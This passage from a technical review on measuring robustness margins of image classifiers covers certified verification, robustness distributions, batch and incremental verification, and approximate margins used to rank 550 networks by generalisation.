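The margin is 0.82. A search that follows the gradient from (1, 0) moves along the first axis to (2, 0) and overestimates the margin by 22%. The list of solutions is complete, so comparing their distances proves which tie is nearest, without branching or relaxation.

The number of solutions grows quickly with the degree and the number of inputs. For a general polynomial of degree d in n variables, the equations have d(1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(n−1)) solutions, including complex ones. That is 4 for the ellipse, but about 6 × 10^47 for degree 10 and 50 inputs. The equations for a particular network may have fewer, but listing all the solutions is realistic only for small problems.

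Because their polynomial problems have 50 or 100 inputs and degrees up to 22, Troxell and colleagues did not solve the equations. They picked a point on the boundary, moved an l-infinity distance of 0.02 away from it, and used a test radius slightly below 0.02. Another part of the boundary might still cross the test region, so they minimised the squared gap inside the region with a local optimiser from 50 random starts and discarded the problem if the result fell below 10^-6.

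This check is not a proof, because a local optimiser can miss a crossing from 50 starts, just as it can miss the nearest tie. The labels of these 22 problems are therefore less certain than the rest. No verifier reported a class change on any of them, which is mildly reassuring. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 16 of the 22 robust, which independently supports those labels.

A second experiment varied one property of the polynomial networks at a time, with five problems per setting and a limit of 300 seconds. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all five at every degree tested up to 16, then four at degree 18, three at 20 and two at 22. It also solved fewer problems as the test radius got closer to the known boundary point, with all five solved at a distance of 0.005, four at 0.001 and one at 0.0001. Raising the number of inputs from 50 to 300 made almost no difference, although it would greatly increase the number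 of solutions to the equations. The work of listing every candidate for the nearest tie grows with the number of solutions, but a verifier only has to keep the gap above zero and can avoid most of that work.

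## Robustness distributions: certified margins for many images and networks

A verifier that checks one radius at a time can still produce margins when run at enough radii. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this for 2,301 image-network pairs, measuring distance in the l-infinity norm. They used 12 fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST, with 100 to 3,072 ReLUs each, all common test cases for verifiers. They tested each network on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out those it misclassified.

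For every pair, they looked for the critical radius, the largest radius within which the prediction provably stays the same. In theory this equals the margin, but a search over a finite list of radii can only place it between the largest radius at which the prediction is proven to stay the same and the smallest radius with a known class change.

### One radius or the whole distribution

Most verification papers report robust accuracy, the share of images for which no change up to a fixed radius alters the prediction. Bosman and colleagues object that someone has to choose the radius in advance, often without knowing which value matters. Robust accuracy also doesn't show how much change each image tolerates, so an image whose prediction changes just above the radius counts the same as one that withstands changes ten times as large.

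The choice of radius can also change which network looks more robust. At a radius of 0.012, which many earlier papers used, every training image is safe on a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLUs, but 93% are safe on one with three layers of 1,024. At 0.04 the order reverses, with 49% safe on the smaller network and 66% on the larger. The distribution of critical radii gives the robust accuracy at every radius, so it shows where the ranking of two networks reverses.

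### Several queries at once

Bosman and colleagues searched a grid of 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Binary search would need at most eight queries, run one after another, but a query can take an hour and some never return an answer. They therefore used k-binary search, which divides the remaining range into k + 1 equal parts and tests the k radii between them at the same time.

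One query's answer can make another query unnecessary, because a proof of robustness at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, and a class change found within one radius also lies within every larger one. If an answer doesn't resolve a query that is still running, the program lets that query continue and starts another within the narrowed range.

Suppose an image has a true margin of 0.06 and k is 2.

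1. The program tests 0.133 and 0.267. The verifier finds a class change within 0.133, so the program cancels the query at 0.267. The radii from 0.001 to 0.131 remain.
2. It tests 0.045 and 0.089. The verifier proves 0.045 safe and finds a class change within 0.089, which leaves 0.047 to 0.087.
3. It tests 0.061 and 0.075. A class change within 0.061 cancels the other query and leaves 0.047 to 0.059.
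4. It tests 0.051 and 0.057. A proof at 0.057 cancels the query at 0.051.
5. It tests 0.059, the only radius left, and the verifier proves it safe.

The margin is therefore between 0.059 and 0.061. The search started nine queries, cancelled three, and waited for five rounds of answers instead of up to eight.

The method works with any verifier that returns yes or no. Bosman and colleagues chose it over direct minimisation, as in MarabouOpt, to avoid depending on a single program. For the 12 networks, they used a CPU-based branch-and-bound verifier with one core and one CPU-hour per query.

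### What the brackets cost

They tested five values of k on the 1,147 correctly classified training images. All five led to the same brackets.

| Queries at once | Queries per image | CPU-seconds per image | Seconds of waiting per image | Cancelled queries | Queries out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.68 | 10,162 | 9,781 | 206 | 5,643 |
| 2 | 11.78 | 12,750 | 6,717 | 1,961 | 131 |
| 4 | 18.33 | 19,582 | 5,574 | 6,499 | 140 |
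| 8 | 28.51 | 27,234 | 4,433 | 15,949 | 86 |
| 16 | 22.46 | 15,657 | 5,878 | 12,398 | 205 |

Running two queries at once cut the waiting time by 31% and raised the CPU time by 25%. Running eight at once cut the waiting time by more than half, but used 2.7 times the CPU time of a single query. This suits someone who wants one margin quickly. For thousands of images, it is more efficient to give each core its own image and run one query at a time, because the images are independent and no core works on a query that another query's answer will cancel.

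Of the 107,495 queries across all settings, 3,432 timed out and 6,205 ran out of memory. Almost all the memory failures occurred in runs with one query at a time, where they ended 39% of the queries. Excluding these failures leaves about 7.8 queries per image, close to the theoretical eight. Bosman and colleagues attribute the poor waiting time at k = 16 to each query getting a smaller share of memory, but the failure counts don't support this well, since running 16 queries at once produced only 205 memory failures.

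At 10,162 CPU-seconds per image, the 1,147 training images took about 135 CPU-days. Theunissen and colleagues measured 10,000 images on each of 33 networks for every version of their training data. Certifying the 330,000 margins for one version at the same rate would take about 106 CPU-years, or 162 days on their 240 cores. If each local solve takes one second, their optimiser needs about three and a half hours for the same 33 networks, but it does not prove its answers.

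This extrapolates across different networks and norms, so it gives an order of magnitude at best. Theunissen and colleagues used l2 distances and, on MNIST, networks with a single hidden layer. The one-hour limit also lowers the figure, because it stops the slowest queries before they finish.

The amount of computation varied widely between networks, and network size does not explain the variation. The table covers training and test images together, with queries run two at a time.

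| Hidden layers | ReLUs | Mean critical radius, training images | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 256 | 512 | 0.037 | 86 |
| 2 layers of 256, only 76% accurate | 512 | 0.030 | 171 |
| 2 layers of 512 | 1,024 | 0.042 | 272 |
| 2 layers of 50 | 100 | 0.058 | 418 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 0.073 | 932 |
| 4 layers of 256 | 1,024 | 0.072 | 1,022 |

The smallest network took almost five times as long as one with five times as many ReLUs. Running time follows the critical radius much more closely than network size. Of the 12 networks, the three with the smallest mean radii took the least time, and the five with the largest took the most. The verifier probably takes longer to prove larger radii, as Reluplex did, so robust networks tend to take longer to measure.

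### Gaps left by time-outs

If every query returns an answer, the bracket is one grid step wide. A query that times out or runs out of memory can leave it wider. In the example above, a time-out at 0.059 would leave a bracket from the proof at 0.057 to the class change at 0.061. Bosman and colleagues call the bracket's width the verification gap and use the bracket's lower end as the critical radius.

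Failed queries widened the bracket for 61 of the 2,301 pairs. Such failures are more common at radii near the margin, where proofs are harder. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) searches the same range of radii, first in steps of 0.02 and then in steps of 0.002 from both sides of the boundary between safe and unsafe. Many of its queries also timed out at the one-hour limit, particularly near that boundary.

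Gaps between the lower and upper bounds matter less for a distribution than for a single margin. The lower bounds on all the margins form one cumulative curve, and the upper bounds form another. The true curve lies between them, so a comparison of two networks is reliable wherever the bands between their curves don't overlap.

### What the distributions looked like

For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical radii were compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues tested the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves. Like the l2 margins that Theunissen and colleagues found, the critical radii have many small values and a long tail of large ones. If the log-normal shape holds, two fitted numbers are enough to estimate a network's robust accuracy at any radius.

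The evidence is weaker than "11 of 12" suggests. With 100 images, the test rejects a distribution only if the curves differ by about 0.14 somewhere, so it can miss moderate departures. When Bosman and colleagues used 400 images for some of the networks, the test no longer supported the log-normal shape. They think the test is too strict for large samples taken from a discrete grid, but the larger sample may instead have revealed a real difference. The log-normal curve is probably a useful approximation for these networks rather than an exact description.

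The test also found no significant difference between training and test images for any network. Here the two curves would have to differ by about 0.19 for the result to be significant. The mean critical radius was lower on the test images for ten of the networks, usually by less than 12%, and equal for the other two. The 12 networks share the same images, so the first 100 test images may be slightly harder than the first 100 training images. A small real difference is also possible, and these samples are too small to tell which explanation is right.

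An image with a large critical radius on one network tended to have a large one on others, but the relationship was loose. Bosman and colleagues measured it with the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and equals 1 when the images have the same order on both networks. Over all pairs of networks, the average was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and individual pairs ranged from 0.13 to 0.82. The correlation was higher between networks with similar layouts. The class reached at the nearest class change also differed between networks. Margins measured on one network are therefore a poor substitute for margins measured on another.

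### Where the method broke down

Adversarial training made the MNIST networks much more robust and much harder to verify. On the less accurate network with two layers of 256 ReLUs, training against a multi-step attack raised the mean critical radius from about 0.03 to 0.27. Time-outs rose from 3 to 178 and CPU time from 171 to 758 hours. Carlini and colleagues had found the opposite on their small network, where more runs finished after adversarial training. The larger radii probably account for much of the extra CPU time here.

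Bosman and colleagues then moved to CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign photographs. They switched to alpha-beta-CROWN on GPUs, ran one query at a time and used steps of 1/255, or 0.0039, the smallest possible change to a pixel value in an ordinary image file. The table shows results for test images. "Failed inside" is the share of images whose bracket contains a failed query, and "no answer" is the share for which every query failed.

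| Network | Training | Failed inside | No answer | Mean critical radius (lower end) | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | ordinary | 19% | 0% | 0.073 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | adversarial | 31% | 0% | 0.290 | 0.003 |
| GTSRB, 6 layers of 1,024 | ordinary | 63% | 0% | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| GTSRB, 6 layers of 1,024 | adversarial | 85% | 0% | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 1,024 | ordinary | 44% | 30% | 0.002 | 0.008 |
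| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 1,024 | adversarial | 30% | 62% | 0.006 | 0.023 |

The gap is a small part of the radius on the MNIST networks but larger than the radius on the others, where the upper end of an average bracket is more than twice the lower end. Leaving out the images with no answer also biases the distribution towards images that are easy to verify. Bosman and colleagues excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis and conclude that complete verification takes too much computation to produce dependable distributions on these two datasets.

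Long running times explain only some of the failures, however. On the ordinary GTSRB network in the table, 291 queries timed out and none ended in an error. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 93 queries timed out and 4,223 ended in errors. Errors outnumbered time-outs by even more on seven convolutional networks. The six that classify GTSRB images had no time-outs and between 564 and 2,108 errors each, and an ordinarily trained one for CIFAR-10 had 5 time-outs and 3,728 errors. The GPUs had 11 GB of memory, and Bosman and colleagues list running out of memory as a main cause of failure. Larger GPUs might therefore have produced usable brackets for some of these networks, while the fully connected GTSRB networks needed more time or better bounds.

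### How many images are enough

Bosman and colleagues checked their sample size by measuring another 400 training images for five networks. The largest change in a network's mean critical radius was from 0.072 to 0.067, and none of the changes was significant. This is about what one would expect from chance, because the critical radii on a typical network have a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.035. With 100 images, the standard error is therefore 0.0035, or 5% of the mean.

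Given errors of that size, a grid step of 0.002 is finer than a mean requires. With a step of 0.02, using the middle of each bracket as the critical radius would give an error of about 0.006 per image, which is small compared with the spread of 0.035 between images. The standard error of the mean would grow by less than 2%. The coarser grid would save about three queries per image, and these are the queries closest to the margin, which are the most likely to take a long time. With a fixed budget, it is better to measure more images coarsely, unless the goal is to study the least robust images, whose radii may be well below 0.02.

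Estimating the robustness of the least robust images also takes larger samples. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose summarising a network by the radius that 95% of its correctly classified images withstand. With 100 images, their confidence interval for this radius runs from the second-smallest measured value to the eleventh-smallest. With only 20 images, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the sample contains none of the least robust 5%, so no interval made from the measured values can be reliable.

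They repeatedly sampled the critical radii of three MNIST networks to see how many images the intervals needed to tell two networks apart. This took at least 200 images with no assumption about the distribution, and about 100 assuming a log-normal distribution. With fewer images, both methods usually reported a tie instead of picking the wrong network. By this summary, the network with two layers of 512 ReLUs ranks ahead of the one with four layers of 256 because it has fewer images with very small critical radii, even though its mean critical radius is lower (0.042 against 0.072).

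Testing more images doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the random seed used in training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small network on MNIST, changing only the seed and stopping each copy when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They ran alpha-beta-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each copy. At a radius of 0.007, it proved 54.3% of the images safe on average, with a standard deviation between copies of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. For networks that classified photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost, the largest standard deviation in the certified share was 11.8 points.

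These figures partly reflect the choice of one radius. The average share that alpha-beta-CROWN proved safe on MNIST was 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008, so a shift of 0.001 in this range changes the share by about 30 points. Critical radii that differ by about a seventh between copies would be enough to produce the reported spread. Le and Cao also count only proofs, so an image that timed out after five minutes counts the same as one with a class change. Some of the variation may therefore reflect how easy each copy was to verify.

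They also split the 100 images into halves and checked whether the copies that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.96, so 50 images were enough to rank the copies. On the Mars images it was as low as 0.31. The number of images needed for a comparison depends on the dataset, and comparing architectures requires several training runs of each. Bosman and colleagues usually had one trained network per architecture, so their results compare particular networks rather than architectures.

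### Reusing conflicts from larger radii

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse part of the work from one radius at the next. When a branch-and-bound verifier proves that a combination of ReLU states can't lead to a class change, their method records the combination as a conflict. The conflict still holds at any smaller radius, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. At each later branch, a SAT solver, a program for true/false formulas, compares the states fixed so far with the recorded conflicts. It may rule out the branch at once or work out the state that another ReLU must have.

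The one-ReLU network from the first section has ties at −1 and 2 for the input x = 0. Suppose the first query has a radius of 1.5. With the ReLU inactive, the only tie is at 2, which is out of range, so the verifier records "inactive" as a conflict. It then finds the tie at −1 in the active case. If the next radius is 0.75, the verifier can skip the inactive case and check only the active one, where the smallest gap is 0.625.

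Conflicts found at one radius can't be reused at a larger one, because a combination that is impossible within 0.75 may be possible within 1.5. This limits the gain in a binary search. After a proof, every later radius is larger, so the search can't reuse that proof's conflicts. It can reuse only conflicts from queries that found a class change or timed out, and a query that finds a class change quickly may record few. In the example, a verifier that tried the active case first would have stopped without recording any.

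Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and searched for the margins of 1,000 MNIST test images to a precision of 0.001, on a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 of the 1,000. Searches recorded an average of 107 conflicts each, but these had an effect only about eight times.

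### Verifying similar images together

A verifier can also share work across images. MIPVerify, by Tjeng and colleagues, handles one image at a time. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, which is built on MIPVerify and proves several images safe in one integer program. All the images in a batch have the same class and test radius.

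1. BaVerLy runs each image through the network and notes which ReLUs are active. It groups images that differ in as few ReLU states as possible, because a ReLU with different states for two images must be unstable in a joint problem.
2. For each image in a batch, it computes bounds separately for the first few layers, up to a chosen middle layer.
3. It writes a single integer program for the remaining layers. The values entering them may come from the range of any image in the batch.
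4. If the program has no solution, every image in the batch is safe. Otherwise the solution identifies one suspect image. BaVerLy checks that image alone, removes it and continues with the rest.

The third step needs a way to say "in this range or that one". Suppose a unit in the middle layer outputs between 0.2 and 0.5 for one image and between 0.9 and 1.1 for another. A single range from 0.2 to 1.1 would include values such as 0.7, which neither image can produce. BaVerLy instead gives each image a binary variable, I_1 and I_2, and requires I_1 + I_2 = 1. For the output y, it adds

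y ≥ 0.2·I_1, y ≤ 0.5·I_1 + 1.1·(1 − I_1), y ≥ 0.9·I_2, y ≤ 1.1.

If I_1 = 1, y must lie between 0.2 and 0.5, and if I_2 = 1, between 0.9 and 1.1. The same two variables apply to every unit in the layer, so the solver can't mix ranges from different images. The variable that equals 1 in a solution also identifies the suspect.

The middle layer and the separate ranges are both important. MNIST images are at least 0.33 apart in l-infinity distance, so a region of pixel space that covers two of them also contains a great many unrelated inputs. When Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen merged images at the input with a single range per pixel, the program proved at most two images safe in ten hours. BaVerLy resolved all 98 in 1.36 hours.

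They compared BaVerLy with MIPVerify on sets of 100 images from one class. The table shows five of the 20 comparisons.

| Network and class | Radius | Proven safe, of correctly classified | MIPVerify, hours | BaVerLy, hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100, digit 1 | 0.03 | 96 of 100 | 23.63 | 5.75 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100, digit 2 | 0.03 | 79 of 90 | 8.80 | 5.70 | 1.5 |
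| MNIST, convolutional, 5,704 ReLUs, digit 0 | 0.03 | 99 of 99 | 27.22 | 8.00 | 3.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 3,604 ReLUs, digit 2 | 0.05 | 78 of 91 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 7,144 ReLUs, class 0 | 0.001 | 37 of 39 | 2.64 | 1.07 | 2.4 |

The average speed-up was 2.3. It ranged from 1.4 to 2.6 for the first 100 test images, which mix all ten classes and so include fewer similar images. The time per image fell by a factor of up to four between sets of 10 images and sets of 1,000. But Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured this at a radius of 0.00001, where almost any image is easy to prove safe, so the effect may be weaker at radii close to the margin.

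Batches help least at radii where an image is only just safe, and a search for margins spends most of its time there. Images that BaVerLy had to check separately had smaller logit gaps than those it proved safe in a batch, and at least half of them did have a class change within the radius. Images also have different margins, so after a few steps of the search they need different radii and no longer fit in one batch. Batches could still speed up a first round of proofs at a small radius that most images withstand, though Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen did not test this.

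Nobody has yet combined conflict reuse with batches. Even if both average speed-ups carried over in full and multiplied, the combined speed-up would be 3.1, reducing the extrapolated 106 CPU-years to 34.

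## Ranking 550 trained models with approximate margins

Researchers who study generalisation often need margins for hundreds of convolutional networks, far more than a complete verifier can handle. Jiang and colleagues, who considered exact distances intractable, applied the first-order estimate at hidden layers as well as at the input. For a hidden layer, they treated its activations as the input to the remaining layers and estimated how far the activations would have to move to produce a tie between two classes. They summarised the margins at each of four layers with five statistics, including the median and quartiles, and fitted a linear formula to these statistics to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy.

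A comparison of two CIFAR-10 networks gave them a reason not to rely on input margins alone. The network with 85% test accuracy had larger margins at its hidden layers than the one with 55%, but slightly smaller margins at its input.

### Why hidden-layer distances need normalising

Networks trained on the same dataset share an input space, so their input margins are directly comparable. Their hidden layers, however, have no common scale. If we multiply the weights and biases that feed a ReLU layer by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the network's outputs don't change, but the layer's activations and margins become ten times larger.

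Jiang and colleagues therefore divide each margin by a measure of the layer's spread. They compute the variance of each unit's activation over the training images, add up the variances and take the square root. Multiplying the layer's activations by 10 multiplies both the margin and the spread by 10, so their ratio stays the same.

The correction works only if every unit in the layer is rescaled by the same factor. For example, if the last hidden layer has two units, each with variance 1 and a weight of 1 in the logit gap, an image with a logit gap of 1 has a margin of 1/√2. The spread is √2, so the normalised margin is 0.5. Multiplying only the first unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but the margin becomes 0.995 and the spread 10.05, so the normalised margin falls to 0.099.

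### The competition

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, describe a contest to predict generalisation. Entrants submitted code that takes a trained network and its training images and returns one number. The organisers ranked the networks by that number and compared the ranking with their order by actual generalisation gap. Nearly all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, so ranking them by gap is essentially the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

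The 550 networks are divided into eight tasks, numbered 1 to 9 without a Task 3. The networks within a task were all trained on the same dataset but differ in settings such as depth, batch size and weight decay. Entrants could develop their code on Tasks 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the winner was decided by results on Tasks 6 to 9.

The official score was conditional mutual information. It measures how much information an entry's ranking provides about the true ranking beyond what the training settings already provide, so a program gets little credit for detecting, for example, which networks are deeper. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning entry, which assessed the quality of a network's internal representations by measuring how well the hidden layers group images by class and how accurately the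 network classifies blends of two training images.

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) studied the 550 networks after the competition in *Input margins can predict generalization too*. All three had worked with the precise optimiser in the study of corrupted data, but Mouton judged it too slow for this many networks. They instead approximated margins for up to 5,000 training images per network, about 2.4 million image-network pairs in total. At the rate Bosman and colleagues measured for small MNIST networks, certifying that many margins would take about 770 CPU-years, and many queries on these larger networks would probably fail.

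### Searching along a few directions

Mouton and colleagues suspected that the nearest tie was the wrong thing to look for. The border pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are black in every training image. Brightening those pixels slightly may be enough to produce a tie, but no real digit looks like that, so the tie is little help in predicting accuracy on new digits.

They therefore searched only along the directions in which the training images vary most. Principal component analysis finds these directions and orders them by how much of the variation each explains. They chose how many to keep with an automatic rule based on the bend in the curve of explained variation, which left three to eight directions per dataset, out of 784 or 3,072. They call the resulting distance a constrained margin.

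The first-order formula carries over to this smaller space. Let p_1 to p_m be the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and let P be the matrix with these directions as its rows. The search may only reach points of the form

x' = x + β_1 p_1 + … + β_m p_m.

Because the directions are at right angles and have length 1, the l2 distance from x to x' is the length of the list β. Near x, the logit gap g is approximately

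g(x') ≈ g(x) + β_1 (∇g · p_1) + … + β_m (∇g · p_m).

The numbers in brackets are the slopes of the gap along each direction, and together they form the vector P∇g. The right-hand side is a linear classifier with m features, so the formula for linear classifiers gives

constrained margin ≈ g(x) / ‖P∇g(x)‖.

With all components included, P∇g has the same length as ∇g, so the formula gives the ordinary estimate. Removing components cannot increase the denominator, so the constrained estimate is never smaller than the ordinary one.

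Restricting the margin estimate to directions in which the data vary can reverse a ranking. Suppose images have two features and vary only along the first. Networks A and B both have a logit gap of 1 at some image, and the gap's gradient is (−0.1, −1) for A and (−0.5, 0) for B. The ordinary estimate is 0.995 for A and 2 for B, which makes B look better. Along the first feature alone, the estimate is still 2 for B but rises to 10 for A, because A's nearby tie depends on the second feature, which never changes in the data.

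### The iterative search

The formula is only as good as the linear approximation, so Mouton and colleagues also adapted DeepFool, which applies it repeatedly:

1. Start at the image x and note its predicted class.
2. At the current point, compute the logit gap to each rival class and the gap's slopes along the chosen directions. Divide the gap by the length of the list of slopes to estimate the distance to that rival.
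3. Pick the rival with the smallest estimate and move a quarter of the way to its estimated tie.
4. Clip every feature to the lowest and highest values in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the distance from x changes by less than 0.01 or the number of steps reaches 100.

The original DeepFool takes full steps, does not clip, and stops as soon as the prediction changes. Shorter steps let the search correct its direction more often. Clipping matters more here than for ordinary margins, because constrained ties lie farther from the image. It improved the ranking slightly on average and considerably on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. But clipping changes each pixel separately, so a clipped point may no longer lie in the chosen directions, and then it solves the constrained problem only approximately.

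The stopping rule also introduces an error. In a linear network with a tie at distance 2, each step covers a quarter of the remaining distance. The fifteenth step adds less than 0.01, so the search stops and returns the previous point, at distance 1.964, which is 1.8% short of the tie. If the tie were at distance 0.2, the search would return a point at distance 0.164, which is 18% short.

The search takes one to two minutes per network on one Nvidia A30 GPU, or 9 to 18 hours for all 550.

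### Which distance ranked the networks best

For each network, Mouton and colleagues averaged the margins of 5,000 correctly classified training images, or as many as were available in the two smallest datasets. They compared the ranking by average margin with the ranking by test accuracy using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 1 means full agreement, and guessing would give 0 on average.

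| Task and images | Networks | Test accuracy | Constrained margin | Ordinary input margin | Hidden margin, first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, CIFAR-10 | 96 | 67–86% | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 2, house numbers | 54 | 70–95% | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 4, CINIC-10 | 96 | 54–68% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 5, CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | 64 | 25–67% | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 6, flowers | 96 | 58–74% | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
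| 7, pets | 48 | 45–52% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 8, Fashion-MNIST | 64 | 90–94% | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| 9, CIFAR-10, augmented | 32 | 84–93% | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Average | | | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

The constrained column uses the iterative search, and the other two use the first-order estimate. On average, constrained margins ranked about 83% of model pairs correctly, hidden margins 75% and ordinary input margins 62%. On the flowers and Fashion-MNIST tasks, networks with larger ordinary margins tended to be slightly less accurate.

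The comparison favours hidden margins, because Mouton and colleagues chose the first layer after seeing that it worked best overall. Averaging over all layers gave 0.42, and using only the last layer gave 0.35. The best choice also varies between tasks. The last layer reached 0.83 on Task 1 but only 0.11 on Task 4. Someone who doesn't know the test accuracies can't tell which layer to use.

Constrained margins averaged 27.0 on the competition's score across Tasks 6 to 9, compared with 22.9 for the winning entry. Mouton and colleagues did not use those four tasks to develop the method.

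Two checks support the choice of directions. On CIFAR-10 and the flowers, ranking the networks with ten randomly chosen components worked much worse than with the ten that explain the most variation. Adding more components lowered the correlation until it matched that of ordinary margins. An ordinary tie looks identical to the original image, while a constrained one has blacked-out regions, changed colours or, in one picture of trousers, a faint shoe.

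The method compares networks of different depths poorly, and on CIFAR-10 the networks with two and six convolutional layers follow two separate trends. It did worst on Task 5, where test accuracy varies most and where using more components helped instead of hurting. Mouton and colleagues found no single training setting that explains the poor result.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) also uses a margin other than the shortest distance, a "generalization interval" measured in a given direction. The paper proves that, under a linear approximation, a larger logit gap raises a lower bound on this interval.

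### Did more precise distances rank the networks better?

For ordinary input margins, the first-order estimate gave better rankings than the iterative search, with an average correlation of 0.24 compared with 0.09 in the paper by Mouton and colleagues. More precise distances therefore seemed to make the predictions worse.

Mouton's thesis repeated the comparison and found a smaller difference. On Tasks 4 and 5, pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead of being standardised, which makes the margins about ten times smaller. As in the linear example, a tolerance of 0.01 then stops the search well before it reaches a tie. Mouton reduced the tolerance to 0.001 for these two tasks, and the correlation on Task 4 rose from 0.22 to 0.64. Constrained margins are larger, and their correlations hardly changed.

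| Average correlation over the eight tasks | First-order estimate | Iterative, full steps | Iterative, quarter steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input margin | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Hidden margin, first layer | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Constrained margin | 0.58 | not reported | 0.66 |

With the corrected tolerance, the iterative search with full steps did slightly better than the first-order estimate. The version with quarter steps, which finds closer ties, still did worse. The method hardly mattered for hidden margins, where some layers have more than 500,000 activations, even though the iterative versions took about ten days to compute on one GPU.

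Greater precision helped with constrained margins, so the failure of ordinary margins does not show that precision is useless in general. More likely, ordinary margins failed because the shortest distance to a tie has little to do with accuracy on new images, and measuring it more precisely cannot change that. The constrained search looks at fewer points, so the distance to its nearest tie is never smaller than the true margin and is usually larger, yet this distance was the better predictor.

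Mouton concludes that measurement noise is not the reason input and hidden margins fail. For input margins, the evidence for this conclusion is good but incomplete, because even the quarter-step search finds only a local solution. If its errors were larger for some networks than for others, they could hide a real relationship between margin and accuracy. Certified margins would rule this out, but Mouton and colleagues computed none for these networks.

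### How close iterative methods come to the minimum

How likely such errors are depends on how far iterative methods usually end up from the nearest tie. A search that has crossed the boundary gives an upper bound on the margin, and *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) uses distances from DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack as such bounds. A search that stops before the prediction changes does not guarantee an upper bound, and neither does the first-order estimate, which produces no point to check.

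*AttackBench* compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The reference for each image is the smallest distance that any attack found. An attack scores 100% if it matches the reference on every image.

On CIFAR-10 with l2 distance, DDN was the best attack, scoring 92.9%. For l-infinity, the best was a version of APGD that targets several rival classes in turn, scoring 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so the benchmark turned it into a minimum-norm attack by searching for the smallest budget that works. No attack reached 100%, so pooling several attacks still finds shorter distances than any one of them.

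DeepFool was among the worst attacks in *AttackBench*. Its l2 score on CIFAR-10 was 40.6% in one software library and 32.3% in another. DeepFool stops as soon as the prediction changes, and the version that scored 40.6% used only about a quarter of the permitted passes. *AttackBench* did not test Mouton's modified version, which keeps refining the point after the prediction changes. The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet with l2 distance, one implementation of APGD scored 95.9%, while the original code scored 36.2%.

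The score measures how far the attack's average distance falls below the largest reference distance for that classifier, as a percentage of how far the average reference distance falls below it. A score of 93% can therefore mean that the distances are more than 7% too long on average. If the largest reference distance is 1 and the average is 0.5, an attack that scores 93% has an average distance of 0.535, which is 7% too long. If the average reference distance is 0.2, the same score corresponds to 0.256, which is 28% too long. Margins often have a long tail of large values, so the second case may be closer to reality. The reference distances are themselves only upper bounds on the exact margins.

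Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, used MIPVerify to compute exact distances for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They also ran seven attacks on each image and kept the shortest distance, which was on average between 2.04% and 4.65% longer than the exact one. A straight-line fit to these shortest distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact ones.

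A pool of seven attacks would take far less computation than certification, and it would be a stronger test of ordinary margins than a single DeepFool search. Its accuracy on networks as large as the 550 competition networks is unknown, because Marro and Lombardi could check it only where MIPVerify gave exact distances. If its error on the competition networks were also 2% to 5%, replacing its distances with exact ones would change few rankings, because an error of that size matters only between networks whose average margins are nearly equal.
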